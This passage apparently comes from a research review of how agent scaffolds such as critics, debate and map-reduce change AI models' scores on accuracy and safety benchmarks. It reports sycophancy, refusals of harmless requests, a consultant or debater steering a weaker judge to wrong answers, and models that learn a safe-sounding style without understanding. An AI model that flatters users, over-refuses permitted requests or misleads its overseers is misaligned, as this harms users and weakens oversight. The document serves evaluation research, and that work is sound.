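That comparison kept the model, prompt template, settings and extraction rule the same. An eight-point gain on that many questions is far larger than chance would produce, even in a single run. But the system can work through several rounds of retrieval and reasoning, so the extra computation may account for part of the gain. Comparing the system with a vote among answers generated without retrieval, using the same number of tokens, would measure that part. Even so, the gain and Kim and colleagues' results together suggest that Buskila's null result applies to small models with simple retrieval rather than to retrieval in general.

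### Search tools and memory

Controlled multiple-choice results for live search tools and memory are harder to find. A search tool has the same weaknesses as retrieval from a fixed collection, and it can also return the test questions. The medical studies largely avoid this by choosing the documents in advance.

Memory is hard to test on separate questions. If the agent starts each item afresh, its memory can only hold notes on that item, which the model's context usually contains anyway. If it keeps its memory between items, the score depends on their order and on whether the memory stores any answers. In Liu's HotpotQA experiment, adding a working memory to an agent that already had every other component lowered its score, but this was a single small run, so it is only weak evidence that an unneeded memory can do harm. A fairer test would use related questions, where what the agent learns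 from one helps with the next.

### Asking a model to check itself

In self-correction without outside feedback, a model reviews its own answer with no new evidence, much like a critic that is another call to the same model. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that after one round of review, accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmark CommonsenseQA fell from 64.0% to 37.5% for Llama 2 and from 82.0% to 79.5% for GPT-4. Each model answered only 200 questions, so GPT-4's loss of five answers could be chance, but Llama 2's loss of 53 could not.

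Huang and colleagues suggest that the answer options cause part of the problem. CommonsenseQA's distractors tend to be related to the question, so asking the model to find problems with its answer can push it toward another option. The wording of the request also matters. GPT-4-Turbo dropped from 84.0% to 81.5% when told that its answer might be correct or incorrect, and to 74.5% when told to decide whether the answer was correct and find the problems if it was wrong.

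These models are now old, and later results are more mixed. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports gains from self-correction and steadier gains from correction with outside sources. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that the effect depends on the task. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) compared answers before and after revision in 29 open models, on reading comprehension, arithmetic and cause-and-effect questions. Revision fixed some wrong answers and spoiled some correct ones in the same settings.

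An agent could benefit from accepting only some revisions, but it would need to predict which ones improve the answer. That means assessing the replacement as well as the original, since both may be wrong. Without a good predictor, a filter is as likely to reject a useful revision as a harmful one.

Differences in model strength may explain part of the disagreement. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that two weaker models corrected their errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. It proposes that a strong model's remaining errors are deeper and harder to fix.

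A low repair rate is especially limiting for a strong model because it has few errors to repair. Strong models probably change right answers less often, as GPT-4 did in Huang and colleagues' tests, but even a few such changes can cancel the gain from repairs. A model that scores 90% and repairs 15% of its errors gains 1.5 points, which it would lose by spoiling just 1.7% of its right answers.

### Debate for a judge who lacks information

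Researchers on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, use multiple-choice questions differently. Two strong models argue for opposing answers, a weaker model or a person acts as judge, and the score is the judge's accuracy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes this procedure from discussions among equal agents that end in a vote.

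A common version of debate, used by Khan and colleagues in 2024, draws on QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long passages. The debaters can read the passage, but the judge sees only the question, the two answers and the debate. Also in 2024, Kenton and colleagues had weak language models judge stronger ones on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding, where the advantage of debate was smaller.

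This test differs from a debate among equals because the judge can't see the passage. When copies of one model all see the same question, they have no private evidence to share, so discussion can only combine what each could have worked out alone. Here, the judge starts without the evidence needed to answer the question. A debater can supply it, and the other debater has a reason to point out anything misleading. Voting over nine answers from the judge can't replace the debate, because the judge would still be guessing without the passage.

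The choice of baseline matters as much in studies of debate as in other comparisons. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that several studies, including those by Khan's and Kenton's teams, found judges less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

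That rule puts the baseline at a disadvantage. A judge who always trusts the consultant scores 50%, however much the consultant knows. If the consultant could choose its side and were right 90% of the time, the same judge would score 90%. Forced consultancy is a reasonable model of a deceptive adviser but not of an honest one, so debate's advantage over it doesn't show that debate is better than asking the stronger model directly.

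*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which judges agreed more with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), language models judged claims about Covid and climate. A consultant who argued for the truth helped them more than a debate did, but one who argued for a falsehood sharply lowered their accuracy. Debate was safer, especially for the weaker judge.

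Later work shows that debate doesn't help every judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) measured judges' beliefs before the debate to separate its effect from what they already knew. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40% (p = 0.044) and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26% to 78.95% (p = 0.068). Neither result is strong evidence by itself, particularly since the paper tested several models and settings. But they suggest that a persuasive debater can lead a judge that is already right about 85% of the time to abandon correct answers.

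Adversarial debate may also be too difficult for a weak judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a procedure in which the two strong models work through their disagreement step by step and try to agree. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average but lowered those of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. The paper attributes this to capable judges learning from the conflict itself, while weak ones find it easier to check an agreed solution. However, the two models can agree on a wrong answer, which is a risk for oversight.

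### When a component is likely to help

A component most clearly helps when it supplies information the baseline lacks. Before building a retrieval system, a researcher can paste an ideal passage into the prompt for a sample of questions the baseline got wrong. If the model still gets them wrong, better retrieval won't help.

Combining models can improve accuracy if they make different mistakes. In Yun and colleagues' pool, the general model scored 55.2% on MedMCQA and the biomedical model 47.0%. If their errors were unrelated, at least one of them would be right on 76% of the questions. If the biomedical model were right only on questions the general model also got right, that figure would be 55.2%. The team of models scored 60.0%, which is consistent with the models having somewhat different knowledge, but Yun and colleagues don't report how much the models' errors overlapped.

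A team also needs a way to recognise the right answer when its members disagree. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which helps explain why voting and debate produce similar results. A researcher can check how much models' mistakes overlap with little compute, by running each model alone and counting the questions that only one of them answers correctly.

Almost any component looks useful when the baseline is weak. For example, adding a critic to GPT-5.4 with reasoning off could raise the score by several points merely because it makes the model reason before its final answer. Researchers should therefore turn on easy improvements, such as reasoning, before testing whether the critic adds anything.

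### From short questions to longer tasks

A small difference in accuracy on single questions could in principle become a large difference in how often an agent completes long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps and every step must succeed. An agent that succeeds at each step 95% of the time completes 36% of such tasks. With a component that raises the rate per step to 97%, it completes 54%, and with one that lowers the rate to 94%, it completes 29%. The calculation assumes that the agent can't recover from a mistake and, more doubtfully, that the component has the same effect on every step as it has on an exam question.

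Fu and colleagues also ran the same seven configurations on GAIA, a set of 165 assistant tasks that involve web searches, files and other tools. The single agent used about 460,000 tokens per task, 14 times as many as on an MMLU-Pro question. They repeated the GAIA runs with Qwen3-32B in place of GPT-4.1.

| Configuration | MMLU-Pro, GPT-4.1 | GAIA, GPT-4.1 | GAIA, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 86.3% | 37.6% | 30.9% |
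| EvoAgent | 85.8% | 36.4% | 24.2% |
| LLM-Debate | 79.2% | 37.0% | 17.6% |
| Jarvis | 76.7% | 46.7% | 26.1% |
| ChatEval | 70.8% | 38.2% | 19.4% |
| AutoGen | 70.2% | 35.8% | 18.8% |
| CAMEL | 60.5% | 39.4% | 25.5% |

With GPT-4.1, the ranking on MMLU-Pro did not predict the ranking on GAIA. CAMEL came last on MMLU-Pro but second on GAIA. Jarvis scored almost ten points below the single agent on MMLU-Pro but nine points above it on GAIA. EvoAgent's lead across the ten shorter benchmarks did not carry over to GAIA.

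Each GAIA figure comes from one run of 165 tasks, so most of the gaps could be due to chance. Jarvis has the largest lead, at 15 tasks. The rule of thumb for paired differences gives this lead a p-value of roughly 0.02, which wouldn't be significant after correction for six comparisons. With Qwen3-32B, all six teams scored lower than the single agent. The results are too noisy to show which team is best at long tasks, but they don't support choosing a team by its MMLU-Pro score.

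The scaffold may matter far more on such tasks than on exam questions. Fu and colleagues also ran GPT-4.1 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a planner, a solver, a verifier and a writer. This setup completed 110 of the 165 tasks, compared with 62 for the single agent, and used about a ninth as many tokens. On the hardest level it completed 18 of 26 tasks, compared with 5 for the single agent. The time limits, tools and other conditions differed, so the result can't be credited to the four roles. But the gap of 29 percentage points between these two scaffolds for the same model is larger than any the study found on MMLU-Pro.

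In *Single-Agent Scaling Fails Multi-Agent Intelligence*, Hu, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that score better on ordinary benchmarks also coordinate better with others. They gave 41 Qwen and Llama models ordinary benchmarks (MMLU-Pro, GPQA, mathematics and programming) and questions about coordination. Between the first and third generations of Qwen, the scores of models with about 8 billion parameters rose from 23% to 64% on the ordinary benchmarks. On the coordination questions, scores for models of that size stayed between 20% and 35% from the first generation to Qwen 2.5.

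Models that scored between 60% and 80% on the ordinary tests had widely varying scores on the coordination questions. Some of that variation is noise because there were only 198 of these questions, and answering questions about a cooperative game is not the same as playing one. Even so, Hu and colleagues' results are a reason to test a component meant for teamwork on tasks that require agents to work together.

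## Measuring safety properties with multiple-choice questions

Developers who add a critic to make an agent safer want to know whether it worked, and MMLU doesn't measure safety. Several popular safety tests also use multiple-choice questions. On most of them, the correct answer is the true, fair or safe option, and a program scores the answers just as it scores exam questions. But a high score means something different on each test, and the format itself can change the score more than adding a critic does.

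### Five safety tests

| Test | Subject of the items | Meaning of a high score |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | common false beliefs | the model picks the truth over a popular myth |
| BBQ | people from different social groups | the model answers from the passage, without relying on stereotypes |
| Model-written sycophancy items | opinions, after a user has revealed theirs | the model often picks an answer the user would disagree with |
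| SafetyBench | seven categories of safety problems | the model recognises the safe option |
| WMDP | knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers | the model has hazardous knowledge, so the risk is higher |

TruthfulQA has 817 questions whose wrong answers include popular misconceptions. A question in this style might ask what happens to people who go outside with wet hair and include catching a cold as a wrong answer. A high score can reflect resistance to myths or just broader factual knowledge. The test may also have been in the model's training data, since Balepur and colleagues found nearly half of the sampled questions online.

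BBQ (Bias Benchmark for QA) covers nine kinds of social bias, including race, age and religion. Here is an invented item of the same type:

> A 24-year-old and a 79-year-old were trying to order a taxi with an app. Who was struggling with the phone?
>
> A. the 24-year-old
> B. the 79-year-old
> C. there isn't enough information to tell

The correct answer is C, and a model that picks B is relying on a stereotype. In other items, called disambiguated, the passage gives the answer. If this passage added that the 24-year-old kept asking for help, the correct answer would be A. These items identify models that avoid bias by never committing to an answer. If half the items are of each type, a model that always picks C scores 50%.

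Anthropic used a language model to write the sycophancy items. In each one, a user reveals details such as their job, age or politics and then asks for the model's opinion. The sycophantic answer is the one that fits the user's views, and the model scores a point for picking another. A perfect score is not ideal, because it would mean that the model contradicted every user. If every item has two options and the users are evenly split between them, a model that ignored the user and always gave its own opinion would disagree with about half of the users and score about 50%.

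*SafetyBench* (2023) has 11,435 questions from Chinese and English sources. The questions involve dialogues, everyday situations, comparisons of which option is safer, and safety knowledge. A high score shows that a model can recognise a safe answer, but not that it can write one.

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) measures knowledge related to biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Researchers use it to test methods that remove or block such knowledge, so a successful safety component lowers the score. A component that garbles the agent's output also lowers the score and so looks successful, although it would look harmful on an exam benchmark. Counting unreadable answers separately is therefore even more important on WMDP than on exam benchmarks.

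### Safety scores that follow general ability

A larger model usually knows more facts, so it will probably score higher on TruthfulQA even if nobody worked on its honesty. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how common this problem is. They use the title word for presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety. Their method has three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC and MedQA, and put the scores on a common scale.
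2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of these scores that varied most from model to model. This sum is the model's capabilities score, and it captured about 71% of the variation in the results.
3. They ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

For comparison, two capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. Ren and colleagues count anything below 0.40 as low.

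| Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (moral knowledge) | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| GPQA, as used in research on supervising AI | 0.78 |
| BBQ, disambiguated items | 0.77 |
| BBQ, ambiguous items | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy items | −0.67 |
| WMDP, scored so that less knowledge is safer | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks in the study mostly followed general capability. TruthfulQA scores correlated more strongly with general capability than capability benchmarks did with each other on average, so a developer can raise the score just by training a bigger model. The two kinds of BBQ item behaved so differently that a combined BBQ score is hard to interpret. More capable models tended to be more sycophantic and to have more hazardous knowledge, so better general performance doesn't make a model safer in every respect.

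The models ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, and a range this wide makes high correlations more likely. The weaker correlations are also imprecise. With 26 models, a correlation of −0.37 has a 95% interval from roughly −0.66 to 0.02, so the true correlation between capability and scores on the ambiguous BBQ items may be too strong to call "low".

At least one of these relationships may have changed since 2024. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested five newer models on sycophancy items. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, which usually rank above the other three on general benchmarks, were the least sycophantic. Five models are too few to establish a new trend, but the result suggests that more capable models needn't be more sycophantic.

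Comparing two configurations of one model avoids part of the problem because neither starts with a more capable model. But adding a component can make an agent more capable. If a critic raises an agent's TruthfulQA score by four points, the researcher should also test the agent with and without the critic on MMLU. A similar gain there would suggest that the critic makes the agent more accurate in general, with no special effect on misconceptions.

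### Six models in four configurations

Gringras also studied how an agent's scaffold changes its safety scores. His main experiment used the February 2026 versions of two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, and of Mistral Large 2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model ran in four configurations:

- **Direct.** The model answers in a single call.
- **ReAct.** The model reasons, uses a tool, reads the result and continues, for up to five rounds. It has a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the prompt.
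- **Critic.** A second call to the same model looks for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content in the draft, which the first agent may then revise once.
- **Map-reduce.** One call splits the task into sub-questions, separate calls (the workers) answer them, and a last call (the reducer) combines their work into a final answer.

The tests were TruthfulQA, 800 BBQ items, 500 sycophancy items, and 500 prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench. XSTest and OR-Bench measure whether a model refuses unsafe requests without also refusing harmless ones. Of the 500 prompts, 375 are harmless requests that can look dangerous, and 125 are unsafe. These prompts have no answer options, so a language model judged the replies.

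Gringras registered his main hypotheses before collecting data, although he added the sycophancy items and Mistral's model later. He analysed 60,112 of the 62,808 answers collected. Most of the excluded answers were sycophancy answers collected from an older Gemini model by mistake, so Gemini 3 Pro has no sycophancy results.

| Configuration | Safe or correct answers | Change from direct, with 95% interval |
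|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | – |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 points (−1.2 to −0.2) |
| Critic | 75.0% | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.2) |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 (−8.1 to −6.4) |

ReAct and the critic each caused a statistically significant loss, but both losses were small enough to count as equivalent to no change under Gringras's two-point margin. Map-reduce caused about one additional failure for every 14 questions.

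The ReAct result is weak evidence about agents that search the web, because the tools gave the model no new information. Only about a quarter of the logged ReAct runs used a tool. A configuration error also limited every call to 1,024 tokens, which may have cut off some answers. On the refusal prompts, 42% of Gemini's logged replies were at least 1,000 tokens long. With Gemini excluded, ReAct's loss was 0.4 points and no longer significant.

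### What the critic changed

The critic's small average effect is misleading because it combines large effects in opposite directions. The table gives changes in percentage points on items that the same model answered in both configurations.

| Test | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | +0.63 | +4.13 | −19.35 |
| BBQ | −0.21 | −7.55 | −8.31 |
| Sycophancy items | +0.28 | +2.06 | +0.24 |
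| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.24 | −0.48 | +6.68 |

The critic improved answers on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, but made answers on BBQ worse. A test set with more TruthfulQA questions and fewer BBQ questions could have shown an overall gain. The equivalence result therefore applies only to this mix of tests and does not show that adding a critic has almost no effect.

On BBQ's ambiguous items, where the correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information, the critic raised accuracy from 96.8% to 98.6%. On disambiguated items, it lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9%. The critic evidently made agents more reluctant to name a person even when the passage gave the answer, a problem that a developer who tested only the ambiguous items would have missed.

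In a follow-up with 300 BBQ and 300 TruthfulQA items, Gringras varied the reviewing instructions but kept the number of calls at four. Minimal instructions changed each model's BBQ accuracy by less than four points compared with a direct answer. Strict instructions to look for bias lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. On disambiguated items, the share of "can't tell" answers rose from 9.4% to 31.6%. Strict instructions to look for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA accuracy in every model, by up to 18.7 points for Llama 4.

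The losses on BBQ clearly depended on the critic's instructions, because the extra calls alone did little. The evidence on TruthfulQA is less clear, since minimal instructions had already given Llama 4 a gain of 10.3 points. Gringras reports these results without the statistical tests he had planned. The results also don't show whether the word "bias" caused the losses or whether any demand for strictness would have too. A developer could test this by giving the critic equally strict instructions that don't mention bias.

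### How map-reduce lost the answer options

In map-reduce, one call split a question into sub-questions and usually left out the answer options. The workers then wrote free-text answers, and the reducer, which received the whole original question, had to convert those answers into an option letter.

In the taxi example, a worker might be told only to work out which of the two people was struggling with the phone. If the instruction omits the option "there isn't enough information to tell", the worker may name one of them, and the reducer could then accept that answer and choose B. This is only an illustration, but it is consistent with the rise in DeepSeek's biased answers on ambiguous BBQ items, from 2.7% to 28.9% under map-reduce.

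Gringras logged the text each call received in 150 map-reduce runs. Half of the original questions contained visible option letters, but only eight of the 423 worker calls did.

To test whether the missing options caused the losses, he added the options to every worker's prompt and told the workers to take them into account. Five models each answered 100 TruthfulQA and 100 BBQ items. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 200.

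| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

For four of the five models, restoring the options recovered a substantial part of the loss. The share recovered is uncertain, especially for GPT-5.2, whose 95% interval runs from 4% to 67%. The note also changed the workers' instructions, so the recovery may not be due entirely to the options.

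Two other comparisons support the explanation. When Gringras asked five models to reason at length with the answer options still visible, their scores changed by between −0.4 and +5.5 points. Map-reduce lowered their scores on the same 200 items by 5.5 to 30 points, so longer reasoning alone can't explain the losses. He also tested DeepSeek on 50 BBQ items using a map-reduce program from LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents. Accuracy fell by 4 points with this program, whose workers received the original question as well, compared with 28 points with his own version.

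Missing options also made models falsely appear severely biased in Gringras's tests of commercial agent frameworks. The software had left the answer options out of the BBQ prompts, so no model ever gave the "can't tell" answer. He found the error only by reading the exact text the models received.

The 7.3-point loss is real for anyone who runs these tests through this scaffold, but given these results, it doesn't show that splitting up work makes a model more biased or less truthful. Most users ask questions without answer options, so the workers would have none to lose. However, a scaffold that drops answer options could also drop a safety instruction or an important fact from the user's request.

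### Opposite effects on sycophancy

Averaging over models can hide as much variation as averaging over tests. The score on the sycophancy items is the percentage of answers that didn't follow the user's view. Map-reduce raised the average score by only 0.4 points, but the results varied widely between models.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce | Change, direct to map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
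| Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 32.2 | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 45.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 41.4 | 37.0 | 30.4 | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 31.8 | 33.4 | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 | 10.8 | 15.6 | 29.8 | +18.8 |

Opus lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8 on the same questions. The average would badly mislead a company that used Opus. Each figure comes from nearly 500 items, so chance can't explain changes this large.

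Part of Llama 4's gain could have come from map-reduce making some answers random, which would move its score on two-option items from 11% towards 50% without any real improvement. Randomness can't explain the change in Opus's score, which started near 50% and moved away from it.

Gringras looked for a cause in the sub-questions. Some repeated the user's politics, values or stated opinions, so the workers could still see which answer would please the user. When the sub-questions contained these details, 74.6% of the final answers were sycophantic, compared with 60.3% when they didn't. Opus's sub-questions contained them on half of the items, and Llama 4's on a quarter, so splitting the question may have hidden the user's views from Llama 4's workers more often. But he came up with this explanation after seeing the results, and the user's politics may come up mostly on questions that invite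 agreement anyway. DeepSeek's sub-questions also contained these details even more often than Opus's, but its score fell by only 4.2 points.

The overall score on the refusal prompts also combines a good effect with a bad one. Map-reduce cut GPT-5.2's refusals of harmless requests from 57.1% to 37.1%, but it cut Llama 4's refusals of unsafe requests from 94.4% to 83.2%. Harmless prompts make up three quarters of this test, so a scaffold can raise a model's score by making it more willing to answer everything. Developers should report results for the two kinds of prompt separately.

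Gringras calculates that the choice of test explains 15.1% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of scaffold only 0.5%. The first figure partly reflects how much harder the sycophancy items are to pass than the BBQ items. The second is an average, and the scaffold had very large effects in particular cases. For example, DeepSeek's TruthfulQA score varied by 47.5 points across the four configurations.

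He also estimated how reliably an overall safety score would rank the models if the tests and scaffolds changed. The estimate was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. That range covers both a useless ranking and a very good one, so he advises against deciding whether to release a model based on a single combined score.

Gringras, the study's only author, built its software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the tested models. Choices about prompts or answer extraction could have favoured Opus without his noticing. When he left Opus out, the loss from map-reduce was 5.6 points and still highly significant, so the main finding doesn't depend on that model. He has published the code, and another team could repeat the study with software built using a different model.

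### The same questions with and without options

The map-reduce results led Gringras to test the question format itself. He prepared 220 questions in multiple-choice and open-ended versions. Five models answered each version both directly and through a scaffold in which three workers received the full question and a fourth call combined their answers, for a total of 4,400 answers. The differences below come from unrounded figures.

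| Test | Questions | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy items | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Facts about AI models | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Removing the options raised scores on all three safety tests and lowered them on MMLU. The drop on MMLU would be expected if options help models find the right answer. On a safety question, however, an option can also lead the model to an unsafe answer. The multiple-choice version of a sycophancy item shows the model the answer that would please the user, while the open-ended version lets it discuss both sides. This could explain part of the gap, because a model that takes no side isn't agreeing with the user.

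The format also changed which model ranked as least sycophantic. GPT-5.2 ranked first with answer options, at 57.1%, and scored 60.0% without them. Opus rose from 42.1% with options to 75.0% without them, which put it first. Mistral also gained more than 30 points. Adding 20 points to every multiple-choice score to correct for the format would therefore be far too much for GPT-5.2 and too little for Opus.

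The gap on TruthfulQA amounts to fewer than two of its 30 questions, and the gap on BBQ to about three of 60. The sycophancy gap amounts to about 14 of 70 questions and is much harder to attribute to chance. For the facts about AI models, the 95% interval runs from −16 to +15 points, so the small difference there doesn't show that the format has no effect on factual questions.

The scoring also differed between the two versions. A program checked the multiple-choice letters against the key, while a language model judged the open-ended answers with separate instructions for each test. A lenient judge could have created some of the gaps. Gringras had another language model review 30 of the open-ended BBQ answers. It found no lenient judgements, but no person has regraded the answers. On MMLU, three questions made little sense without their options, and excluding them reduced the gap in direct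 answers from 8.8 points to 6.0.

The method of detecting refusals can matter just as much. An earlier version of the study detected them by searching for keywords. Gringras found that this method would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings, compared with the language-model judge he had originally planned to use.

### Choosing a safe answer and writing one

Wang, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Fake Alignment*, had already found a much larger gap between the two formats. They wrote open-ended questions on fairness, personal harm, legality, privacy and social ethics, 75 in all, judging by the reported percentages. They used safe answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo and similar models as the correct options, and harmful answers obtained with known jailbreak methods as distractors. As a control, they prepared 100 ARC science questions in both formats.

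| | Multiple-choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, average of 14 models | 76% | 82% |
| Safety questions, average of 14 models | 51% | 95% |
| Safety questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 96% | 100% |
| Safety questions, Baichuan2-13B | 45% | 100% |
| Safety questions, MOSS-SFT | 11% | 95% |

Most of these models could handle multiple-choice science questions, and nearly all wrote safe answers, but many failed to pick the safe option. Wang and colleagues concluded that the models had memorised a style of answering sensitive questions without learning what makes an answer safe. To test this, they trained two of the weakest models on the text of the safe answers. Both then scored 100% on the open-ended questions, but on the multiple-choice questions one gained 12 points and the other lost 4.

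A strict scoring rule probably made the gap look larger than it was. For the safety questions, the researchers swapped the order of the options and gave credit only if the model chose correctly in both orders. They don't describe using this rule for the science questions. With two options, a model that guessed at random would pass 25% of the items, and one that always answered A would pass none. Three of the 14 models scored below 25%, which suggests that a preference for certain letters caused some of their failures. The scoring rule doesn't fully explain the gap, but the science questions are a weaker control than they seem.

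The open-ended scores may also be too high. GPT-4 checked whether each reply contained harmful content, and a vague reply can pass that check even if the model misunderstood the problem. The general pattern has some independent support. Gringras cites a 2024 study by Mou and colleagues in which most models did worse at judging content than at writing it.

*SafetyBench* is more favourable to multiple-choice tests, reporting that models' scores on its questions correlate with how safely the models write. Scores in the two formats can correlate even if they are very different. For example, if three models score 50%, 60% and 70% with answer options and 90%, 94% and 98% without them, the correlation is perfect and the average gap is 34 percentage points.

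The results in *Fake Alignment* show a weaker version of the same pattern. Across its 14 models, the rank correlation between scores in the two formats is about 0.49. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.81, so the true relationship could be strong or absent. Baichuan2-13B is one of the clear exceptions. It matched GPT-3.5-Turbo's perfect open-ended score but scored 51 points lower on multiple-choice questions.

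The correlation in SafetyBench supports using multiple-choice questions for a quick first ranking of many models. The gap in *Fake Alignment* is a reason not to treat the score as the share of safe answers a model would write. Conversely, a model that writes safe text may still choose badly among options. Wang and colleagues argue that this matters for agents, which often have to choose between possible actions.

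Both studies compared different models, so neither shows whether a component that improves an agent's multiple-choice score also makes its written answers safer. Gringras's format experiment is a partial check because it tested two configurations in both formats. With options, direct answering and the scaffold with three workers each produced 772 correct answers out of 1,100. Without options, they produced 843 and 837. This scaffold made almost no difference overall in either format, but the results might differ between formats for a scaffold with a larger effect.

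A safety critic could easily affect multiple-choice and open-ended answers differently. On BBQ, it might make the agent choose "can't tell" more often, while in open-ended answers it might only add a sentence of caution. A developer can check this by running the agent with and without the critic on the same questions in both formats. If only the multiple-choice score improves, the developer has no evidence yet that users will receive safer answers.

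## Safety-relevant failures that accuracy does not record

An agent that admits it doesn't know a drug's safe dose scores zero on a benchmark, the same as one that confidently gives a wrong dose, even though the wrong dose is far worse for a patient. Some other failures don't affect the score because they are too rare to occur during the test or are actions rather than answers.

### When declining is better than guessing

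Suppose two configurations answer the same 100 four-option items. Configuration A always picks an option. Configuration B adds a critic and may decline to answer if its confidence is low after the critic's objections.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Score with one point off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% | 60 |
| B | 76 | 6 | 18 | 76% | 70 |

A leads by four points on accuracy, but B leads by ten if one point is deducted for each error. With a penalty of λ per error, A scores 80 − 20λ and B scores 76 − 6λ. The scores are equal when λ is 4/14, or about 0.29, and B leads at any larger penalty.

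If both configurations gave the same answers on the 82 items that B attempted, A got 4 of the other 18 right and 14 wrong. Random guessing would get 4.5 of those 18 right on average, so A's whole lead in accuracy could come from luck. Frary's correction for guessing deducts only a third of a point for each wrong answer, but it still puts B narrowly ahead, by 74 to 73.3.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that accuracy scoring is one reason models keep producing hallucinations, plausible falsehoods stated with confidence. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, guessing can't lower a model's score and may raise it. Developers who optimise for such benchmarks therefore encourage guessing. In one example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in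 three attempts.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for "I don't know". They want to change how these benchmarks are scored, because a few separate hallucination tests would have little influence while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model with probability p of being right can then expect to score

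p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. For 0.75 the penalty is 3, although the paper mistakenly prints 2. The correction for four-option school exams corresponds to a threshold of 25%, the success rate of a blind guess.

The right threshold depends on how much harm an error would do. At 0.9, which might suit a medical agent, A scores −100 and B scores 22. Both configurations need the same instruction about the threshold, because otherwise nothing prompts A to decline. With that instruction, A might decline as sensibly as B does, and the critic would then add nothing.

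The researcher should also check which items B declined. A got 14 of those 18 wrong, compared with the three or four errors expected if B had declined at random. An overcautious safety critic could also produce 18 refusals, but many of them would probably be on items the baseline answers correctly.

### Calibration

An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. To measure this, a researcher asks for a probability with each answer and groups the answers by stated confidence. If group b contains n_b of the n answers, then

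expected calibration error = Σ (n_b/n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

An agent that claims 95% confidence on every item but gets only 80% right has a calibration error of 15 percentage points.

A low calibration error doesn't make the stated confidence useful. An agent that claims 80% confidence on every item and gets 80% right has an error of zero, but a user can't tell which answers to check. Suppose another agent claims 95% on 80 items and gets 76 right, then claims 20% on the other 20 and gets 4 right. Its accuracy and calibration error are the same as the first agent's, but a user can see that the 20 low-confidence answers need checking. The Brier score captures this difference by averaging the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The first agent scores 0.16 and the second scores 0.07, where lower is better.

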